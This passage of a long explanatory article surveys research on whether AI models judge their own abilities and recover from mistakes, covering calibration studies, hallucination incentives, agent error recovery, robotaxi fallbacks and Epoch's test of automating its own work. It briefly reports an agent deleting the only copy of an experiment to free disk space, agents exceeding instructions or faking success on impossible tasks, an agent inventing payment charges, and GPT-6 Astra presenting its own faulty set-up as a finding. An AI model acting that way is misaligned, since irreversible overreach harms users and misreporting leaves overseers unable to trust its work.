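| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
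| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one sketch in 20, yet after the task it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. ChatGPT-4 identified about as many sketches as people did, but its estimate also rose, while people's estimates fell slightly and became more accurate. Nobody received feedback in the main round, so participants had to judge their scores from the attempt itself. Cash and colleagues suggest that people drew on the experience of struggling to find an answer, which chatbots lack.

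This was not true of every model or task. Both Claude models judged themselves more accurately after the trivia than before it. People's estimates of their trivia scores fell too far, to 9.7, below the 11 they would get right by guessing at random.

On trivia, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.65. People had 0.50, which means their confidence did not indicate which of their answers were right. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because people barely did better than chance on the questions and had little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. On the sketches, where people knew many of the answers, their AUROC was 0.79, a difference from ChatGPT-4's 0.76 that could be due to chance.

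Averages can also make people's self-assessment look more accurate than it is. On the trivia, people expected an average of 11.2 right answers and got 11.5, but the typical person's estimate was off by 3.5 questions, with some far too high and others far too low. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that training people through feedback and encouragement to reflect makes them better calibrated.

### Would you take the job?

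Judging an answer is easier in one respect than judging a task in advance, because the answer can be inspected. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how confident models are, before attempting programming tasks, that they will succeed. All three experiments used Claude and GPT models, and the first two also used Meta's Llama models.

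In the first, models read 1,140 short programming tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one. The researchers warned them that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. They also turned off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but newer and more capable models were generally no better at this than others. The exception was the Claude family, in which more capable models were less overconfident and tended to tell the tasks apart better.

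In the second experiment, a model was offered nine programming contracts, one after another. It could decline each contract, or accept it and gain a hypothetical dollar for working code or lose one for faulty code. It could see all its earlier contracts and their results. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. On average, accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing, while perfect choices would earn $4.50 over the nine contracts.

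GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures and earned about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate. Its profits rose, but it did not get better at telling the tasks it could do from those it could not.

A model can earn more by acting on the discrimination it already has, without improving it. Suppose a model can do 70% of the contracts in the half it feels surer about and 30% of those in the other half. If it accepts all of them, its gains and losses cancel out. If it accepts only the surer half, it earns 70 − 30 = 40 cents per accepted contract, or about $1.80 over nine offers.

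Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their own estimates. They mostly did. Each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent level of confidence, and all were cautious about risk, as people usually are. The trouble was in the estimates. A contract with a probability *p* of success is worth

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) dollars

on average, so accepting pays only if *p* is above 50%. Suppose a model adds 30 percentage points to every estimate. A contract with a 30% chance of success then seems to have a 60% chance. The model expects to gain 20 cents and accepts, but on average it loses 40. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate stayed above the true rate of 50%.

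In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real, multi-step software problems. After every step, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the work revealed how hard each problem was.

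The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, so at first they got better at telling these from the problems they would fail. Their confidence also rose slowly on the problems they would fail, which later undid the gain. This may be because working on a problem for longer resembles progress even when it leads nowhere. Reasoning models were no better than the other models at judging their chances of success, although they did well on the lifespan questions.

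The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether programmers would have judged their chances better. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Do exams teach models to guess?

Unlike the contracts, most AI tests don't penalise failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that this teaches models to bluff. In one example, they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

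The first part of their argument is that some errors are unavoidable when a network learns to imitate text, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the network should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong after this basic training, unless it declines to answer.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts *c* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points from answering. Answering and declining are equally good when

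*p* = *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With no penalty, the break-even confidence is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. It rises to 50% with a penalty of one point, 75% with a penalty of three and 90% with a penalty of nine. School exams have used the same calculation. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which put the break-even confidence at 20%, the success rate of random guessing.

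Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will favour the ones that guess. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each error loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

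Kalai and colleagues proposed adding penalties to existing tests and stating the break-even confidence in the instructions. One objection is that this helps only if a model can tell when its chance of being right is below that level. The contracts stated their penalty in advance, and overconfident models still accepted too many of them. A model that states 80% confidence when its true chance is 50% will answer even if the instructions require 75%. The objection is weaker against adding penalties during training, since they might also correct the model's confidence estimates.

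Tests are not the only thing that encourages chatbots to sound certain. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that the people whose ratings shape chatbots are biased against answers that express uncertainty, and better tests would not change that bias.

A third difficulty is that refusing to answer also has drawbacks. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a guess that is right 30% of the time, while someone asking about a drug dose would not. No single penalty for wrong answers suits both, though stating in each question the confidence level at which a guess breaks even partly solves this. A company may also fear that users will leave a chatbot that often says it doesn't know for one that always answers.

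AA-Omniscience uses a one-point penalty, and scores on it have risen steeply since its launch. The rise fits Kalai and colleagues' argument but does not confirm it, because the models' knowledge has also grown over the past year.

### Training a model to predict its own success

If self-assessment is a skill, developers may be able to train it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried this with six small open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before answering a question, the model had to decide whether to attempt it or hand it to a stronger system. To determine the correct decision, the researchers first had the model try each question five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were.

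The simplest method, training the model to output the correct decision, often ruined its ability to solve problems. Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its original performance in mathematics, so many of the decisions it had learned no longer matched what it could do. Reinforcement learning worked better. The model wrote a short rationale and a decision, and training rewarded it when the decision was correct. Its F1 score, averaged over the two possible decisions, rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, and it solved problems as well as before.

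The gains transferred unevenly to other subjects. After training on science alone, Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 in mathematics, almost as high as after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised its science score only to 0.51. Its score on Python programming, which neither training included, rose from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. It still chose to attempt about nine in ten programming problems, although it could solve only 68% on a single try.

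A model might achieve this by learning which problems are generally hard, without learning anything about itself. Yang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model's decisions with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The decisions matched the model's own success rate more closely than OLMoE's, so the training seems to have taught it some self-knowledge.

The standard for mathematics was generous, however, because a problem counted as solvable if the model solved it at least once in five attempts. A problem that a model solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance of meeting that standard, so a model's decision to attempt a problem does not mean it is likely to succeed on the first try. The study also tested only small models, so it does not show whether the same training would help a frontier model.

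### Asking about effort

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and three smaller models made predictions from tables of data, such as medical records and social surveys. A model's rating of its own skill at a whole task was a comparatively poor guide to its success. The subject of the data was not a safe guide either, because a model could predict one column of a table very well and another no better than chance.

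Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then answer questions borrowed from psychology. The models rated seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability to do it and how pleasant it was. High effort or low ability ratings usually predicted failure at least as well as low confidence did, while pleasantness predicted little. In most models, some other rating separated successes from failures better than confidence did. The best rating's AUROC, a measure of this separation, was about 7 to 10 points higher than that of confidence, averaged over groups of models. This somewhat exaggerates the benefit, since the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results.

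The best question depended on the task. Effort was the best guide on reasoning tasks, but confidence and ability were more often best on tasks that required recalling facts, where a wrong answer can take as little effort as a right one. A learned combination of all the ratings did better still, but it needs questions with known answers to learn from.

The researchers then had six of the models reflect before each hard question and decide whether to answer it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of its answers right, and this rose to 41.5% when it first considered its confidence, effort and ability together. DeepSeek V3.2 got 38.2% right when it had to answer everything and 53.4% when it could decline after considering all three. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same increase was only from 52.4% to 53.2%. Its advance ratings became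 more informative when it considered effort and ability, but it rarely declined the questions it went on to get wrong.

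## What does AI do when its first approach fails?

A model that judges its own ability well can decline some of the tasks it would fail. It will still make mistakes in the tasks it accepts, and the outcome depends on whether it can correct them.

### The steps of recovery

Suppose an agent has to email a shop's monthly sales total to a manager, and its program returns zero. The agent first has to detect the failure by noticing that a busy shop must have sold something. Then it has to find the cause, which might be that the program read the prices as text.

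The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Retrying makes sense if a server was briefly unavailable, but a program that misreads prices will misread them every time, so the agent should switch to another method. If it has already overwritten the sales file, it should restore the saved copy. If either of two columns could hold the price, it should ask the manager. If the sales records don't exist, it should stop and say so. After any repair, it has to check that the new total is right.

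### How much repair is worth

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate is

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

The same reasoning gives the length of task an agent can handle. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues show that an agent with a success rate of *p* per step completes a task of *H* steps with probability *s* when

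*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and any unrepaired mistake fails the task, it has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.8%, and it has the same chance of finishing a task of 346 steps, about five times as long.

These calculations assume that every step is equally risky and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. The second assumption is badly wrong for real agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 recorded runs, most of them in software engineering or on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

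Some of that difference may be because certain tasks are hard throughout. But mistakes also cause other mistakes. In the first third of a run, an AI judge classified 58% of mistakes as new and the rest as consequences of earlier ones. In the last third, it classified only 39% as new.

Clustering of mistakes has a mixed effect on the 37% figure. For the same total number of mistakes, more runs will contain none, but the runs that go wrong will be harder to fix. The assumed 80% repair rate is also unlikely to apply equally to all mistakes, because the misunderstanding that causes a mistake can also keep the AI from noticing it.

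### Can models correct their own answers?

Early evidence was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, without outside feedback on whether those answers were right. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

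A model that is usually right can easily lose more accuracy than it gains by reviewing its answers. If it is right 95% of the time, correcting half of its wrong answers adds 2.5 percentage points, but making 2.6% of its right answers wrong cancels that gain. GPT-4's accuracy did rise, to 97.5%, when researchers let it revise only the answers they knew were wrong, which meant it could not make any right answers wrong.

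Independent attempts worked better than debate. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

A stronger model may correct a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 initially answered 66% of questions correctly and then corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model initially answered 94% correctly and then corrected 16.7% of its errors, which were probably harder to correct. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 would still have been wrong on about 25% of the questions and the strongest model on about 5%.

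Later work was more encouraging. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often recovered from errors researchers planted in their reasoning, even when they had not been trained as reasoning models. But a model may find planted errors easier to spot than its own, since they may be errors it would not have made.

Agents also see the results of their actions, which gives them more information to work with. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs and checked whether the agent later resolved each one without help. Agents resolved 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% on web tasks. Newer models did better. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, resolved 45.6% of its errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from later that year,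 resolved 65.9%. The gap was about the same when the researchers compared the two models on the same tasks.

Fixing only some of the errors in a run did little to help agents complete the task. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none.

Rahman and colleagues found a lower recovery rate, 30.5%, using a stricter standard. They looked at the first mistake that took the agent off any path to a solution, and counted a recovery only if the agent then solved the whole task. Software agents overlooked that mistake in their own reasoning 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of cases. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%.

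The researchers attribute this contrast to feedback. A software agent can see from a failing test that its program is wrong, and from a passing test that the repair worked, but many terminal tasks have no such check. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, provides evidence consistent with this explanation. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, but they left out steps when no message prompted them.

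### When old mistakes stay in view

A model's context contains its earlier output, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested whether these mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of the runs.

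The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. This is probably because basic training teaches a network to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with wrong sums.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training had rewarded correct answers, and their written reasoning didn't refer to previous turns.

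Reasoning protected models less in a study that made them look at the mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check the solutions before writing their own. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. Stronger models lost much less accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8% with one wrong solution and fell to 95.0% with two.

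Even after the open-weight models were told that their solution was wrong, their new attempts at a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24 still resembled its structure. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, while taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved it. *FoE* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single stretch of reasoning, where a model's first solution is often better than later ones because the later ones build on errors already in the text.

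People also find it hard to ignore a first idea. In a 2008 study by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, strong chess players found a familiar way to win and then said they were looking for a faster one. But eye tracking showed they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first solution.

Deleting an agent's old mistakes from its record to prevent further harm can backfire, because the mistakes may also have changed a file or a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 319 situations where an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over the task.

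When a note truthfully described the mistake and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. In another version, the researchers rewrote the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. This lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%, possibly because the new model treated the entry as finished. Truthfulness may not explain the whole difference between these results, because the two changes also differed in other ways, such as whether the correct value appeared in a user's message or in the agent's own action.

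### How errors spread unnoticed

In science, a wrong number can pass through several calculations before anything looks odd. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and planted flaws in them, such as a false premise or an altered statistic. It tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and compared each run with one on the same task without the flaw.

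Of the errors whose effects spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 17.1% had disappeared by the end. This figure leaves out errors that stayed within one turn, so the models corrected or contained a larger share of their errors overall. The marking was also strict, since a turn counted as correct only if an AI judge and the human reviewers agreed that it was.

Flawed evidence lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points, but lowered the share of turns in which they moved the task forward by only 1.2 points. Someone tracking only progress would have noticed almost nothing wrong. When the researchers altered data, 58% of the resulting failures appeared at least two turns later.

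### Finding the cause

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied detection, diagnosis and repair separately by giving agents different hints. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges instead. The false charges then spread to a saved memo and, about 50 steps later, to a draft post in another application, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

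The researchers put each model back into its own failed runs at various points after the decisive mistake. They either gave it no hint, told it that it had made a mistake, or told it where the mistake was and what kind it was. The table shows how often the three strongest models then completed the task.

| Model | No hint | Told that a mistake exists | Told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
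| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

Knowing that something was wrong helped the models a little, and knowing where the error was helped much more. Even when they knew where it was, they failed more than half the time, so repairing errors was difficult as well as finding them. Agents often corrected a misplaced click without help because they could see its effect on the screen, but none recovered from a flawed plan without a hint.

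These rates cover only the tasks that each model had already failed. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a normal start, so its 21.7% rate comes from the hardest ones left and is a poor measure of how many of its everyday mistakes it repairs. The rate is also based on only 69 starting points.

No model recovered without a hint 25 steps after the mistake. The harness kept only the last 20 screenshots, so the agents could no longer see where they had gone wrong. They could have reopened the earlier application to check, but in 67% of the runs without hints where the mistake was in a different application, they never did, and none of those runs succeeded.

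Training on 8,577 examples of agents recovering from mistakes raised the recovery rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training on a similar amount of flawless work raised its ordinary success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Models trained mostly on tasks that go smoothly may therefore not learn how to recover when something goes wrong.

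An agent can also keep using a method that fails. Mineault and colleagues describe this happening when Claude Code made chess puzzles. One puzzle gave White the move when Black was already in check, which can't happen in a legal game. Claude Code had feedback and tools for checking its positions, but it kept to the same strategy after multiple failures. The researchers attribute this to poor metacognition and a lack of cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a different approach.

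A wrong diagnosis could produce the same behaviour. If the agent treated each impossible position as a separate slip, composing another one would seem reasonable. It needed to see the repeated failures as evidence against its method. This is one anecdote about a model from 2025, but people often make the same error. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people learned a roundabout way to measure water with three jars. Many kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution, and some failed a problem that the roundabout method could not solve.

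### Fallbacks planned in advance

Developers can build recovery into an agent's harness instead of relying on the agent to improvise. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a list of goals, with the final goal at the bottom and the current one on top. After a failure, the agent has to check whether the current goal still serves the final one and whether it is possible in the present situation. Suppose a household agent can't heat some soup because there is a plate in the microwave. It can either add "remove the plate" to the list and try again once that is done, or give up on using the microwave and go back to the larger goal of heating the soup.

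*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) proposes choosing the possible repairs before the agent starts work. During development, its harness analyses how agents fail at a type of task and removes the repairs that don't suit those failures. An agent that broke a strict format rule, for example, doesn't need a long explanation of how to plan. Programming tools already supply much of this diagnosis, since a compiler usually reports which line of a program is faulty and why.

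Self-driving cars have the most developed fallbacks. When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, the fallback is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Some automated cars may ask a person in the driving seat to take over. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to reach that state by itself, ideally by pulling over out of traffic.

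Stopping is not always safe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights across much of the city. California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo's robotaxis followed the same rule, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars blocked traffic while waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

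Human drivers at the same junctions were also stuck in heavy congestion, but they took turns and steered around the stationary robotaxis. They could settle each case on the spot by watching one another. A small remote team is enough if a fleet's cars need help at different times, but the incident shows that this assumption can fail, because a power cut makes them all need help at once. The incident doesn't show who drove more safely, since there is no count of the human drivers' errors.

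A fallback can also cause harm if the system misjudges what went wrong. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver's car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car carried out its planned response of pulling over and dragged her about six metres.

### Asking for help

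A robot can avoid some failures by asking before it acts. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google describe a method called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot carries out an action if it is the only one that passes a threshold, and asks the person which one they meant if several do.

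The designers set the threshold using practice scenes in which the right action is known. Suppose they have 99 scenes and want the right action to pass the threshold at least 85% of the time. They rank the scenes by the probability the model gave to the right action, and set the threshold at the 15th-lowest probability. If a new scene comes from the same source as the practice scenes, it is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that its right action falls below the threshold is at most 15%.

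This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated. A model that is poor at telling right actions from wrong ones will have to ask for help more often. But the guarantee depends on the new scenes resembling the practice scenes, so it may fail in a home with unfamiliar objects, where a robot is most likely to need help. The robot also depends on somebody being available to answer, as Waymo's cars did.

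### Pressing on when it should stop

Persisting with a task that can't be done is itself a failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes three kinds of task that an agent should decline, explaining what is blocking it. An infeasible task lacks something essential from the start. An ambiguous task has conflicting or incomplete requirements. A trap looks feasible until the agent starts work and finds a hidden obstacle, such as a file that opens normally but is missing half its pages.

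*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that an agent reporting success on an impossible task must have taken an unintended shortcut, which makes such tasks useful tests.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 such tasks by having several models complete ordinary tasks, then removing the tools that every successful run had used. For example, an agent might have to make a payment without a payment tool. Before starting, each of nine models had to judge whether the task was possible, and could reply with a stop signal.

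GPT-5.5 did best but still wrongly chose to continue in 23.5% of cases. The small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. On customer-service tasks that require long chains of actions, DeepSeek V4 Flash went ahead with 99.1% of the impossible tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about 6% of the "impossible" tasks might have been possible, too few to change the overall result.

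An agent that refused every task would score perfectly on this measure, so stopping more often is not always an improvement. The two models that were best at stopping, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also had the lowest success rates on the original, possible tasks, at 51.1% and 50.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest success rate on those tasks, at 59.6%, but wrongly continued with 54.6% of the impossible ones. The models that stopped more may have been better at recognising impossible tasks, or they may have been quicker to give up.

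An agent that persists after a failure can do damage as well as waste time. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a piece of software. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the build. The test scored the run as a success. An audit of all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its own agents had gone beyond their instructions, and named excessive persistence as one possible explanation.

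People also persist with failing plans, especially their own. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students split a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had earlier chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money than students who were told someone else had chosen it.

Dividing the work between agents may help for a related reason. When Cheng and colleagues had one agent plan each task and another carry it out, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. Their agents made this decision before doing any work on the task, so the benefit probably came from assessing feasibility in a separate step, not from removing an attachment to earlier work.

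## Do these weaknesses show in real work?

In most tests of AI, researchers choose the tasks and decide in advance what counts as success. At work, a manager may ask for "a clear chart by Friday" and work out what that means only after seeing the first draft.

Two reports from November 2026 show how differently AI can perform at real work. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind some of the forces between subatomic particles. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes six models' attempts at tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees, although two led its index of general AI capability.

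### Why a proof can be easier than a chart

The Yang–Mills proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page written version, but nobody needs to read it to check the steps in the Lean version. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

An automatic check makes failed attempts cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

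1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a checker can pick out the success. Without a checker, someone has to find about five good answers among the 100. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a system that misunderstands a problem may fail the same way every time. Many jobs, such as sending a customer an invoice, don't allow repeated attempts at all.

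Checkable answers also help developers improve a model because they provide a reliable reward signal for training, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* explains. By contrast, the results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and even then it can be hard to tell which decision caused them.

A mathematical conjecture also states its goal exactly, while an ordinary request leaves much unsaid. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. He adds that it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. Both claims are his own judgement rather than measured results.

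Comparing a proof with office work also means comparing a model's best result with an employee's typical one. A proof still counts if the system failed to solve many other problems, but an employee who gets a third of their reports wrong receives little credit for an occasional brilliant one.

Clear goals and automatic scoring don't guarantee success, however. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards, every run ends in a clear win or loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty it won 17%, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. A run is long, and one poor choice can weaken the player in every later battle.

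Models perform unevenly even across fields where computers can check much of the work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. They ranked it first overall but found it poor at software engineering.

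### Epoch tries to automate itself

In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do parts of his job, and it failed every task. Epoch then built a larger test and ran it in October with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and four other models. Mantell and Stewart describe the test's 11 tasks, which cover five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

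Epoch graded the results with rubrics that listed the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65%. They stress that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

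Small failure rates add up across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 97% of the time would meet all of them only about half the time. Until a model reliably meets every requirement, a person has to check everything it produces, which takes up some of the time the model saves.

Some of the October failures resemble weaknesses found in laboratory tests. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed the failure but presented it as an important finding about the models' abilities. It didn't recognise the fault in its own set-up, so it had no reason to correct the experiment. This also suggests that it judged its own work poorly, though Hong and colleagues don't report how confident it was.

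Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the chart Fable 5.1 produced had too much information to communicate clearly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Fable 5.1 apparently did not learn from the examples what to leave out, which is a failure to generalise. Overall, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement.

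By November, newer models had replaced the October leaders, but the six that Hong tested still fell short of the employee standard. However, Epoch removed a basic charting task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The test gave the models one attempt and nobody to consult, whereas employees can usually ask what a request means, show a colleague a draft and correct it. A new employee under the test's conditions might also miss some requirements. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample of office work. The result is good evidence that these models could not take over the tasks unsupervised, but weaker evidence of how far they fall below a person working under the same conditions.

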